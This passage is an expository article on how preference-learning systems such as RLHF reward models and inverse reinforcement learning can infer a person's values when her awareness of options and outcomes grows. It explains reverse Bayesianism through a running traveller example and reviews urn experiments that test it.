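# Learning human values when the human's own awareness keeps growing

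## Learning preferences from a person who has not thought of everything

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to infer what people want from what they choose, say or do. Engineers use it because a goal written out by hand nearly always leaves something out. Chatbot developers train their models on people's judgements about pairs of answers, and roboticists have a machine watch someone do a task and infer the person's goal. Most of this work treats the person as already aware of every relevant option, outcome and consideration. But people often discover some of these late, sometimes while the system is still learning from them, and a discovery can change what they would choose. The problem is then what to do with the preferences the system has already inferred.

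The principal is the person whose preferences the system is meant to serve. The learner is the system that infers those preferences, and it is called the assistant when it also acts for the principal.

A traveller goes between the same two cities every month and has an assistant book her trips. She knows of two options, the day train and the plane, and the assistant has seen her choose between them at various prices and times. Then a friend tells her that a night train also runs on the route. She learns from a newspaper story that an operator can cancel a trip, when she had only thought about arriving on time or late. After a bad night in a hotel, she realises that some trips are much noisier than others, which she had never considered when choosing. The assistant has a year of her bookings, all from before she had thought of any of this.

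### From choices to a reward

Systems usually learn preferences from pairwise comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure for chatbots. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Engineers collect many of these choices and fit a reward model, a function that scores every answer, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the outcome. For the traveller, these might be price, hours and legroom. If she takes a train that is 40 euros cheaper and two hours slower than the plane, the learner has one data point on how she trades money against time. Fitting the weights to all her bookings is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the options.

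Because predictions depend only on differences between the trips' scores, the data cannot fully determine the scores. Adding a hundred points to every trip's score changes no prediction. More seriously, the data cannot determine the weight of a feature on which the compared options never differed. If every train and plane the traveller compared had been equally loud, her bookings would not show how much she minds noise, even to a learner that had a feature for it.

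In language models nobody picks the features by hand. They come from the network's internal representation of the prompt and the answer, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3. These features may include noise and anything else a person might come to care about, but their weights still come from people's judgements, and people who had not thought of noise did not take it into account.

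Inverse reinforcement learning learns from behaviour instead of judgements. The learner watches someone act and looks for a reward under which those actions would make sense. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats this and pairwise comparison as the same kind of inference. On its account, a person chooses roughly the best option in a set according to their own reward, and the set varies with the type of behaviour. A comparison has two options, both visible to the person, while a demonstration is a choice among all the courses of action the person could have taken. Someone who hits a robot's off switch also chooses between two options, stopping the robot or letting it carry on.

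What ties the choice to the reward is the Boltzmann choice model, the assumption that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here *C* is the set of options, *r(c)* is the reward of option *c*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best option as β grows. For example, if β is 1, the train has a reward of 2 and the plane has a reward of 1, she takes the train with probability e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73.

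The learner can also work backwards from choices to rewards. It starts with some candidate rewards and a credence in each, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. After every choice, it multiplies its credence in each candidate by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the credences so that they add up to 1. The result is a Bayesian posterior over rewards. Suppose the learner has two candidates for the traveller. One gives the train 2 and the plane 1, and the other swaps the numbers. If the learner starts with a credence of one half in each, its credence in the candidate that favours the train rises to 0.73 after one train booking and 0.95 after three in a row. With a realistic number of candidates, the exact sum is often infeasible to compute, and Jeon and colleagues note that practitioners approximate it or keep only the best-fitting reward.

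### Whose list of options?

The learner, or its designer, supplies the set *C*, the features that go into *r* and the candidate rewards for that calculation. The inference is sound only if the principal had the same options, outcomes and features in mind when choosing.

Jeon and colleagues recognise the risk, at least for options. A learner that never observes the set of options may get it wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. She misses a cheaper pack that has more peanuts but a dull wrapper. The robot watching her assumes that she saw both, so it takes the purchase as evidence that she prefers the expensive pack, when she never compared the two. If a traveller doesn't know about the night train, an assistant that has it in its timetable could make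 the same mistake about every day-train ticket the traveller buys.

Methods used well beyond shopping robots make the same assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning, learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation (which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model) all suppose that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. It objects, among other things, that aiming at such a reward treats preferences as static and complete. The traveller's preferences are incomplete before her friend's remark, since she has no ranking that includes the night train, and her old ranking may change afterwards.

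The Boltzmann model has a built-in assumption about that last point. It satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this is part of its appeal. With the rewards above, the traveller's odds of taking the train over the plane are about 2.7 to 1 whether or not a night train runs. That is reasonable if the night train is just one more option, but much less obviously so if thinking about sleeper cabins makes her realise how much she minds arriving tired.

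### Uncertain and unaware

Decision theorists have terms for what is missing in such cases. An act is something a person can do, a consequence is what results from it, and a state is a way the world might be, described in enough detail to determine which consequence each act would have. The person assigns each state a credence and each consequence a utility, a number for how good it would be. On the standard account, a rational person takes the act with the highest average utility, weighting each state by her credence in it. A reward model is in effect the learner's estimate of the principal's utilities.

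At the start the traveller has two acts in mind, train and plane, and two consequences, arriving on time and arriving late. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2013, build the states directly from lists like these. A state assigns one consequence to each act, which gives the traveller four:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
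|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | on time | on time | late | late |
| Plane | on time | late | on time | late |

A person is uncertain when she does not know which column of the table is the true one, and unaware when the table lacks a row, a possible entry, or a distinction between entries. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, calls unawareness "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Anyone who is aware of a claim is also aware of its denial, since a person who can imagine that the airline will cancel her flight can also imagine that it will not. Knowledge is different because nobody knows both a claim and its denial.

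Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a credence of zero, though the two are easy to confuse. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) separates them by behaviour. An event is null for a person if changing what she would get in that event never alters her choices. A traveller who is certain that her plane will fly treats cancellation as null, so a free hotel room if the airline cancels is worth nothing to her. The opposite event is not null, because she cares what she gets if the plane does fly. For a traveller who has never conceived of cancellation, both events are null. She will skim past any ticket clause that depends on whether the airline cancels, including one about what happens if it doesn't.

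What counts as unawareness is partly a matter of choice. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, say that a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision immediately, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, early industrialists were unaware of the global greenhouse effect because they had no concept of it, and someone who knows that jobs affect health is unaware of it if she forgets it while comparing careers. Economists have tended to aim for a narrower notion of unawareness, but the broad one is more useful for a learner, because a traveller who has never heard of night trains can make the same bookings as one who took them as a student and has not thought of them since.

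Ordinary Bayesian learning handles uncertainty but not unawareness. Its central rule is conditionalisation. As Steele and Stefánsson state it in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, when a person learns that some proposition *A* is true, her new credence in any proposition *B* should equal her old credence in *A* and *B* together, divided by her old credence in *A*. Suppose the traveller gives each of her four states a credence of 1/4 and then learns that the plane is late. She rules out states 1 and 3 and gives states 2 and 4 a credence of 1/2 each. As Karni and Vierø put it, in the Bayesian picture new information only ever shrinks the universe. The rule can move credence only from states she has ruled out to other states already in her table. A state that starts at zero stays there, because the numerator is zero whatever she learns, and a state missing from the table has no credence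 to update.

The learner is in the same position with its candidate rewards. If none of them gives weight to noise, no number of bookings will add one that does. The posterior will keep concentrating on the best of the existing candidates, and the learner may become very confident in it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents revise their causal models, describes an agent like this. It acts with certainty that the true model is among those it currently considers, even after surprises have made it discard its earlier beliefs several times. The paper also offers a modified agent that admits its beliefs may be incomplete and values learning something unforeseeable. Other writers reserve some credence for a catch-all proposition meaning "something I have not thought of".

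### How the table grows

Awareness growth occurs when someone first conceives of an option, outcome or distinction. In Karni and Vierø's scheme, if there are *m* acts and each could have any of *n* consequences, there are *n*^*m* conceivable states, so becoming aware of a new act or consequence increases the number of states.

| What the traveller has in mind | Acts | Consequences | Conceivable states |
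|---|---|---|---|
| Train and plane; on time or late | 2 | 2 | 2² = 4 |
| The same, plus cancellation | 2 | 3 | 3² = 9 |
| The same as at first, plus the night train | 3 | 2 | 2³ = 8 |
| Cancellation and the night train | 3 | 3 | 3³ = 27 |
| Cancellation, the night train and noise | 3 | 5 | 5³ = 125 |

In the last row, three consequences become five because a trip that arrives either on time or late may be quiet or noisy, but a trip that never ran is neither.

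The traveller ends up with a similar number of states whether she learns about cancellation or the night train, but the states change in different ways. When she realises that an operator can cancel a trip, she keeps her four old states unchanged and adds five new ones. When she hears of the night train, each of her four old states splits in two. For example, "train on time, plane on time" used to be a complete description of how things might turn out, but now it doesn't specify whether the night train would be late.

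Steele and Stefánsson call it expansion when a person becomes aware of a possibility incompatible with all those she had considered before, and refinement when a new distinction splits possibilities she already knew. In their example, a person wondering what the local cinema is showing tonight thinks the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. Her possibilities expand if she realises that the film could be a drama, and are refined if she realises that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. By this test, cancellation is an expansion and noise is a refinement. The night train is the awkward case because, in everyday terms, the traveller has gained something new to do, yet her table of states has only become more finely divided.

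Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between expansion and refinement holds up. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) uses the example of someone who is given a wrapped book and thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems. Both possibilities can be divided into paperback and hardback, but only the poems can be divided into prose and verse. Short stories, which this person has never heard of, look like a pure expansion. De Canson argues that they are also a refinement, because they were always part of the catch-all, the possibility that the book is something else. This argument requires people to have credences in catch-alls, which many writers on the subject deny.

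When people become aware of new possibilities, their old credences don't fully determine their new ones. In a case from *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, someone has a credence of 4/5 that Jan is on the political left and 1/5 that Jan is on the right, and then notices that people on either side can be libertarian or authoritarian. There are now four possibilities, and her two old credences are not enough to fix a credence for each. Under the best-known rule, reverse Bayesianism, she keeps the same ratio between her credences in the old possibilities.

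A person can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence she already knows about. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but not the link between them. Karni and Vierø, who tell the story, treat a new link as a change in which states a person thinks feasible. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) count the feasible states by multiplying together the number of consequences the person thinks each act could have. Suppose the traveller knows that airlines cancel flights but believes that railways never cancel trains. She thinks the train could have two consequences and the plane three, so she considers six of her nine conceivable states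 feasible. When she learns that railways cancel trains too, she considers all nine feasible.

Chakravarty and colleagues count this as growing awareness, alongside new acts such as fracking and new consequences such as AIDS. The label is a little loose, because Karni and Vierø describe the person as regarding the link as "conceivable but believed to be impossible", so the person already has the idea but gives it zero credence. It belongs with the others mainly because conditionalisation doesn't help with it either.

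### Two parties, two sets of gaps

The assistant can also be unaware of something. Schipper uses the example of a firm worth $100 a share. Its owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price but has never thought of an innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each knows that the other is unaware of something. The traveller and her assistant can easily end up in the same position, for example if the assistant has the night train in its timetable data and the traveller is thinking about noise, but the reward model has no feature for noise. Neither can name a particular thing they are unaware of, because they would have to be aware of it to name it.

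*Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025), a paper on how couples form and part, offers a useful model for gaps in the principal's awareness. In the model, many characteristics of people can bear on whom someone prefers, but each person is aware of only some of them. A person's preference at any moment depends on which characteristics the person is aware of then. Applied to travel, this means that a traveller who has not noticed noise will book the same trips as one who has noticed it and does not mind, so a learner that sees only their bookings cannot tell the two apart. Their bookings may start to differ as soon as the first traveller notices noise.

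Computer scientists have mostly studied gaps in the machine's awareness. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) modify the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, so that the decision maker starts out aware of only some of the available actions. It suspects that there are others and can take a special "explore" action that may reveal one. Whether it can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on the chance that exploring succeeds. If the chance is too low, it never learns to. If the chance is somewhat higher, learning may take exponential time, and it is reasonably fast only above a further threshold. The chance can also change during the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone gets closer with every spot ruled out, while someone who has hunted for a proof for years has growing reason to think that there is none.

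*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) addresses what happens after an agent discovers new situations. The agent has value estimates only for the situations it has already met, so it needs starting estimates for the new ones before it can improve on them.

Both papers concern an agent pursuing its own reward. An assistant that serves somebody else has a further difficulty, because it cannot learn from timetables that the traveller it serves has begun to care about noise. She has to show it or say so. The assistant can also change what she is aware of. If it asks whether she would consider the night train, the question makes her aware of that option, and her answer reflects a larger set of options than her old bookings did.

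## Reverse Bayesianism: keeping old beliefs in proportion

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, a person who discovers a new possibility lowers her credence in each old possibility by the same proportion to make room for it. If the traveller thought a punctual train one and a half times as likely as a late one, she still thinks so after learning that the operator might cancel it. If she then found out that the train was definitely running, conditionalising on that would restore her original credences. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because the discovery changes her credences in the opposite direction to this Bayesian update.

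Karni and Vierø derive the rule from a condition on how a person's preferences after a discovery relate to her preferences before it. The same derivation also gives a result about utilities that matters at least as much for preference learning.

### Preferences before and after a discovery

Suppose that on a shorter route the traveller's only real options, which Karni and Vierø call feasible acts, are a train and a bus. Their theory assumes that she can also rank a much larger set of imaginary contracts, the conceivable acts. Each contract specifies what she gets in every state, which can be a lottery. One contract might give her a punctual journey if the train is late, and a coin toss between a punctual and a late journey if the train is on time. Although nobody sells such contracts, her ranking of enough of them would reveal her credences and utilities separately, which her choice between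 the train and the bus cannot do.

At each level of awareness, Karni and Vierø require her preferences to satisfy five standard axioms from Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 account of expected utility. She can rank any two contracts, and her rankings never form a cycle. No outcome is so bad that she would reject an otherwise better contract over any chance of it, however small. Mixing two contracts with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change how she ranks them. She likes a contract more if it is changed to give her something she likes better in a state she thinks possible. Finally, she prefers some contracts to others. A person who meets all five conditions behaves as if she had a credence in each state and a utility for each consequence, and chose the contract with the highest average utility.

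The five axioms don't tie her preferences before a discovery to her preferences afterwards. She could satisfy them on Monday, hear about cancellations on Tuesday and satisfy them again on Wednesday with entirely different credences and tastes. Karni and Vierø rule this out with an axiom they call awareness consistency. It requires that if any two contracts she could already compare are extended to the new states, and pay the same as each other there, she prefers the same one as before.

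An example shows how the rule about credences follows from awareness consistency. Suppose the traveller gives a credence of 0.6 to the train being on time and 0.4 to its being late. One contract gives her a two-thirds chance of a prize if the train is on time, and another gives her the prize for certain if it is late. Both contracts give her a 0.4 chance of the prize, so she is indifferent between them. Then she becomes aware that the operator might cancel the train, in which case both contracts pay nothing. By awareness consistency, she is still indifferent. Two thirds of her new credence in the train being on time must therefore equal her new credence in its being late, so the ratio between them is still 3 to 2, however much credence she gives to cancellation.

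A similar argument applies to utilities. Suppose a punctual train journey has a utility of 10, a late one 4 and the bus 7. The bus is halfway between the other two, so she is indifferent between taking the bus and tossing a coin between a punctual and a late train journey. Awareness consistency requires her to stay indifferent after the discovery, so the utility of the bus must stay halfway between the other two.

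In general, let π be her credences and *U* her utilities before the discovery. She weakly prefers contract *f* to contract *g* exactly when

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,U(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s \pi(s)\,U(g(s))$$

After the discovery she has credences π* and utilities *U**, defined over a larger set of states and consequences. According to Karni and Vierø's theorem, her preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility both times and

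$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')} = \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')} \qquad \text{and} \qquad U^*(p) = U(p)$$

for all states *s* and *s'* that she already thought feasible and every lottery *p* over the old consequences.

The second equation depends on the choice of scale. Utilities in this theory are like temperatures, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Multiplying all of the traveller's utilities by three and adding five would describe the same preferences. The theorem therefore guarantees only that her new utilities can be put on a scale where they match the old ones. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities stay the same, so the bus is still halfway between the good and bad train journeys.

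Karni and Vierø's original article used a separate axiom, invariant risk preferences, under which a person's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which set of acts she is considering. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that this axiom is redundant because it follows from awareness consistency and the standard axioms. Anyone who accepts those must therefore also accept stable utilities.

If the theory is right, then when the traveller becomes aware of cancellation, an assistant can keep what it has correctly inferred about her utilities. It has to learn the utility of one more consequence, and a year of bookings is still good evidence about the others. This requires that the old consequences describe everything she cares about, and a discovery like noise would put that in doubt.

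### A choice that flips

Her choices may still change. Suppose the bus always runs and always takes the same time, so it has a utility of 7 for her whatever happens to the train. The traveller then discovers that the operator can cancel the train, an outcome with utility 0 for her, and gives this a credence of 0.1.

| What happens to the train | Credence before | Credence after | Utility if she chose the train | Utility if she chose the bus |
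|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.6 | 0.54 | 10 | 7 |
| Late | 0.4 | 0.36 | 4 | 7 |
| Cancelled | | 0.1 | 0 | 7 |

Before the discovery, the train is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so she takes it. Afterwards, it is worth 0.54 × 10 + 0.36 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.84, so she takes the bus. Her credences in a punctual and a late train are still in the ratio 3 to 2, and the utilities of the three old consequences have not changed.

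Awareness consistency allows this reversal because the axiom applies only to pairs of acts that give her the same outcome in the new states. The train and the bus give her different outcomes if the operator cancels the train, since the train ticket leaves her standing on a platform and the bus ticket gets her home.

It would apply if she had discovered something that affected both tickets equally. Suppose she learns about snowstorms that stop all traffic, again with a credence of 0.1 and a utility of 0. The train's expected utility falls to 6.84 as before, but the bus's falls to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so she still prefers the train. She would prefer it at any credence in snowstorms below 1, because the possibility of a storm shrinks the difference in expected utility between the two tickets without reversing it.

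An assistant that did not notice her discovery could easily misread the switch. If it still assumed that she had only punctual and late trains in mind, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and kept the other two utilities fixed, it could explain the bus booking only by lowering the utility of a late train from 4 to below 2.5. It would wrongly conclude that she had come to dislike lateness more, when her attitude to it had not changed.

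### The credence the rule does not supply

The traveller's switch to the bus depended on her credence of 0.1 in a cancellation, a figure that came from outside the theory. If that credence is *x*, the train is worth (1 − *x*) × 7.6, and she switches once *x* exceeds about 0.079. At 0.05 she would stay with the train. In the conclusion of their article, quoted by Chakravarty and colleagues, Karni and Vierø acknowledge that the theory "does not predict the probability of the new events". The traveller might be able to get that probability from the railway's published cancellation record, but someone who has just realised that a new drug could have unknown side effects has no such record to look up.

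When a discovery creates more than one new state, the rule also doesn't specify how to divide the new credence among them. Chakravarty and colleagues propose act independence, the assumption that what one act leads to is statistically independent of what another leads to. Suppose the traveller believed the train was never late, and had a credence of 0.7 that the bus would be on time and 0.3 that it would be late. She then learns that trains can be late too, and gives a late train a credence of 0.1.

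| Train | Bus | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| On time | Late | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Late | On time | 0 | 0.07 |
| Late | Late | 0 | 0.03 |

Reverse Bayesianism gives the first two figures in the last column by reducing each old credence by 10%. Act independence gives the last two by dividing the 0.1 in the same ratio as the old credences about the bus. Without act independence, she could put the whole 0.1 on both being late, or on the train being late and the bus punctual, and still satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

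Whether act independence is reasonable depends on the case. Chakravarty and colleagues think it is plausible for the risk that fracking contaminates groundwater and the risk that imported liquefied gas explodes, but that it fails for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is in the population. Trains and buses in the same bad weather look more like the HIV risks. Where the assumption fails, the person also needs to know the relevant correlation. In every case she still needs to get the 0.1 from somewhere else, because act independence determines how a new credence is spread over the states but not how large it is.

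Discovering a new act, by contrast, splits the old states without adding any others. When the traveller hears of the night train, her credence in each old state becomes the sum of her credences in its parts. These sums must keep their old ratios and still add up to 1, so they cannot change. She still gives a credence of 0.6 to the day train being on time. Her utilities stay the same too, so the day train is still worth 7.6 and the bus 7. She might now prefer the night train to both, but under the theory she cannot reverse her ranking of the other two. This restriction resembles the Boltzmann model's assumption about new options, and thinking about sleeper cabins could make it fail in the same way.

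### Discoveries that rule out old possibilities

The 2013 theory assumes that every state a person thought feasible before a discovery remains feasible afterwards. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) drop this assumption in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* to account for discoveries like the Michelson–Morley experiment. That experiment found no sign of the ether that physicists thought filled empty space, which forced them to think of new possibilities and give up old ones at the same time.

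Their worked example is an injured athlete who is deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, he is sure he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being ready next month, and will otherwise be ready next year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. Taking it would mean rehabilitation, so he could not compete next month, and he might never compete again. The discovery adds a consequence he had not considered, never competing again, and removes the state that had made the drug attractive, in which it gets him ready next month. Taking the drug can now only harm him, because at best he will be ready next year, as he would be without it.

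To allow for this, they weaken awareness consistency so that it holds only for acts that already agreed with each other in the states the discovery rules out. If two acts differed in those states, the person might have preferred one because of what it yielded in a state that has turned out to be impossible, and she would have good reason to change her mind. The conclusion is also weaker, because credences keep their ratios only among old states that survive. In the athlete's case only one does, the state in which he competes next year whether or not he takes the drug, so there is no ratio to preserve. The rule doesn't determine how he should divide his credence between that state and the one in which the drug ends his career.

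The paper defends this all-or-nothing treatment by arguing that evidence can falsify or support a hypothesis but never establish it. A state can therefore drop out, while the states that remain keep their relative credences. This seems too quick, because a discovery can make an old possibility less likely without excluding it. If the traveller learns that the operator usually cancels trains that are running very late, she should probably think a late arrival less likely relative to a punctual one, though still possible. Neither version of the rule lets her do that in one step, and some of the philosophers' counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism are cases of this kind.

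She could revise her beliefs in two steps, first adding the new possibility in proportion and then conditionalising on what she has learned. Karni and colleagues discuss this procedure for the athlete, who would first add the states in which the drug ends his career and only later realise that he cannot be ready next month. He can end up with the same credences by either route, but if he has to decide after the first step and before the second, he may still take the drug, because he still gives some credence to competing in a month. Karni and colleagues suggest testing which way people revise by eliciting their odds immediately after a discovery and again after a delay. If an assistant asked the athlete right after he read the warning label what he wanted, he could give an answer that he would take back by the evening.

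Whether a discovery rules something out also depends on the person. Genetics convinced most biologists that organisms do not pass on characteristics acquired through use, but Lysenko revived the opposite view in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, long after the discovery. Karni and colleagues leave these judgements outside the model. They also give stricter versions of the axiom, one of which restores the 2013 assumption that feasible states stay feasible. Another prevents old states that a person thought impossible from becoming possible, which would exclude the realisation that the bowls of water in the Panama hospitals were spreading yellow fever.

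### Expecting to discover something

The people in the 2013 theory treat their current list of possibilities as complete, however often it has grown. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, describe these people as myopic and add a catch-all consequence meaning "none of the above". With two acts and two known consequences, there are now nine states. The person can fully describe four of them, and the other five involve something she cannot yet describe. If she discovers a third consequence, there are sixteen states, and she can describe nine fully and seven only in part.

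A discovery can raise or lower the traveller's credence in the unknown. Karni and Vierø suggest that as explorers mapped the Earth, people had reason to think that fewer unknown regions remained. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered old questions but raised so many new ones that it increased the sense of how much remained unknown. Suppose the traveller starts with credences of 0.54 in a punctual train, 0.36 in a late one and 0.1 in something else. When she learns about cancellation, she might give it 0.06, keep 0.04 for further surprises and leave her old credences unchanged. Or she might find the news unsettling, give 0.08 to cancellation and 0.12 to further surprises, and cut her old credences to 0.48 and 0.32. In both cases, her credences in a punctual train and a late one stay in the ratio 3 to 2.

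In this model the unknown also has a utility, which is low for someone who fears it and high for someone who finds it exciting. In the example, before the traveller learns about cancellation, the known outcomes contribute 6.84 to the value of the train. With a credence of 0.1 in something else, she takes the train if the unknown has a utility above 1.6 and the bus if it is lower. Two travellers with the same views about punctuality could therefore book differently because one is more nervous about surprises.

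Measuring this attitude is awkward. Karni and Vierø want the person to be able to describe every bet in her present language and settle it once the facts are in, but nobody can write a bet that yields an unimagined consequence in a fully described state. They therefore add acts that yield "whatever turns out to happen" in the states she can describe only in part. An assistant could ask about this in ordinary words, such as by asking how much the traveller would pay to avoid a route she knows little about, but her answer would not separate how likely she thinks surprises are from how much she dislikes them.

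Other extensions use the rule with different theories of choice. Karni and Vierø later showed that the rule still holds without expected utility, as long as people have definite credences. Chakravarty and colleagues describe a version by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid in which people need not settle on a single set of credences after a discovery, and an unexpected event can itself make them unsure which to use.

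### Testing the rule with urns

The axioms describe how a consistent person would revise her credences. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether real people do this in two experiments, reported in a working paper subtitled *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The experimenters then showed them a second urn containing a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and tipped its 15 balls into the first. Participants gave their estimates and selling prices again.

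The experimenters told some participants at the start that the urn contained exactly two prizes, and warned others that new balls might arrive at any point. To pay for accurate estimates, they compared each participant's stated probability with a randomly drawn one. If the stated probability was higher, the participant got a bet on the urn. Otherwise, the participant got a lottery with the random probability of winning. Under this method, participants do best by reporting their real credence.

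In response to the new balls, participants in most groups lowered their estimates for the 80-token prize by about 10 percentage points and those for the 190-token prize by about 13. The ratio between the two estimates did not change systematically in three of the four groups. It did in the fourth, whose members had received the warning and then saw the high prize. In that group, 61 people raised the ratio, 29 lowered it and 10 kept it constant.

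The working paper relied on the failure to detect a change, which is weak evidence that there was none. In a revised version, Becker and colleagues (2022) added Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit no change than some change. These ranged from about 6.6 to 16.4 in favour of no change, and anything above 3 usually counts as good evidence. The highest figure came from the one group that had failed the other test. They think many people in this group moved their ratios in the same direction, but only very slightly.

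The result holds better on average than for individuals. Across the four groups, 68 of 343 people kept their ratio exactly constant, 153 raised it and 122 lowered it. Most of the changes were small, and scores on a reasoning test did not predict them. Still, a learner that serves one person needs that person's credences, so it cannot rely on errors cancelling out across many people.

In the second experiment, 174 people at Warwick drew marbles from virtual urns whose colours they did not know in advance. The pandemic stopped the study before it reached the planned 300 participants. Each person made 30 draws from each of four urns. After every draw, they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each colour seen so far and how many were of colours not yet seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios between the estimates for familiar colours just before and just after a new colour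 appeared. None of the nine tests showed a significant change after correction for multiple testing, though two would have been significant without it. Seven of the nine Bayes factors were above 3.

The two experiments also differ in how much people expected surprises. In the first, even among those who had heard that new balls might arrive, 182 of 193 gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to exactly 100%, leaving no room for anything else. In the second, about a third still expected an unseen colour after the last draw. This may be partly because only the second experiment had a box on the screen for "colours not yet seen", which reminds people that there may be some.

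Some of the agreement with the rule could be due to inertia. In the second experiment, 169 people met a third colour in the second urn. Of these, 75 kept their ratio constant, 46 of them by leaving their estimates for the familiar colours unchanged. That makes sense if they had already set marbles aside for unseen colours, but it was also the easiest option, because a button let them fill in their previous estimate with one click.

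When Becker and colleagues registered a follow-up, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* (2023), they noted that the rule's prediction is "indistinguishable from a null result", so a participant who made no effort would pass the test. They therefore designed an experiment in which the old ratios might stop being valid. The 241 participants drew 40 times from each of three urns. The mix of colours could change after the 30th draw in the first urn, the 20th in the second and the 10th in the third. All participants knew that a change was possible, and 121 of them also knew that any new mix would have five equally likely colours.

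The journal version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, concludes that people do not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new world contains parts of the old one, but that when a regime change is possible, they eventually discard their old model and adopt a completely different one. This conclusion presumably draws on this follow-up.

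This helps to answer the complaint about inertia, since people do abandon their ratios when they have a reason to. It also narrows what the earlier results support. Adding new balls to an urn does not change the number of old ones, so anyone who understood the procedure had a good reason to preserve the ratio, whatever their general policy about discoveries. The traveller does not always know that the old proportions still hold. She may first hear about cancellations because a new company has taken over the line, in which case the old company's punctuality is a poor guide to the new one's.

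The experiments also depart from the theory because participants could certainly conceive of a 375-token ball or a green marble, even though they had not seen one. Becker and colleagues say that it is virtually impossible to create an objectively unforeseeable event in an experiment, and they call their events "reasonably" unforeseeable. Their studies test how people respond to possibilities they had overlooked or ruled out, which fits Steele and Stefánsson's broad notion of unawareness better than the economists' narrow one.

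### Do attitudes to risk stay the same?

The urn studies mostly concern credences. They provide less evidence for the theorem's other half, that a person's utilities for old consequences stay the same after the discovery. The selling prices hint at people's attitudes to the unknown. Before the second urn appeared, people who had heard that new balls might arrive wanted about 135 to 138 tokens for a draw, while those who thought there were only two prizes wanted about 110. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, but they caution that people tend to value uncertain things highly when asked for a selling price, because they think about what they might be giving up.

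Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested the assumption that growing awareness does not change attitudes to risk. Participants chose repeatedly between a lottery and various sure amounts, in three phases. The first and third phases were the same for everybody, so a difference between groups in the third would suggest an effect of the second. In the second phase, one group faced an ordinary lottery. Another knew that it was unaware of some outcomes and knew how many there were, while a third knew that it was unaware of some but not how many. A fourth was unaware of some outcomes without realising it, and a fifth faced a lottery with ambiguous probabilities. The comparison with the fifth group matters because people often dislike ambiguous probabilities even when they know every outcome.

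An experiment with a related design suggests that the assumption can fail. In *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (2016), participants first made choices in environments that differed in how much they knew about the possible states. In periods 17 to 32, those who had started with very imperfect knowledge chose high-variance lotteries less often, and low-variance lotteries more often, than the others. Not knowing what could happen seems to have made them more cautious afterwards.

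Such a shift would make the traveller strictly prefer the sure bus journey to the coin toss between a punctual and a late train, where before she was indifferent. The bus's utility would no longer be halfway between those of the two train outcomes, and an assistant that kept using her old utilities would underestimate how much she wanted to avoid the gamble. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied the environment in which people had gained their experience, while the theory concerns someone who discovers a new outcome of a choice she already faces. The effect might also fade once the person got used to the new possibilities.

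### What ordinary choices reveal

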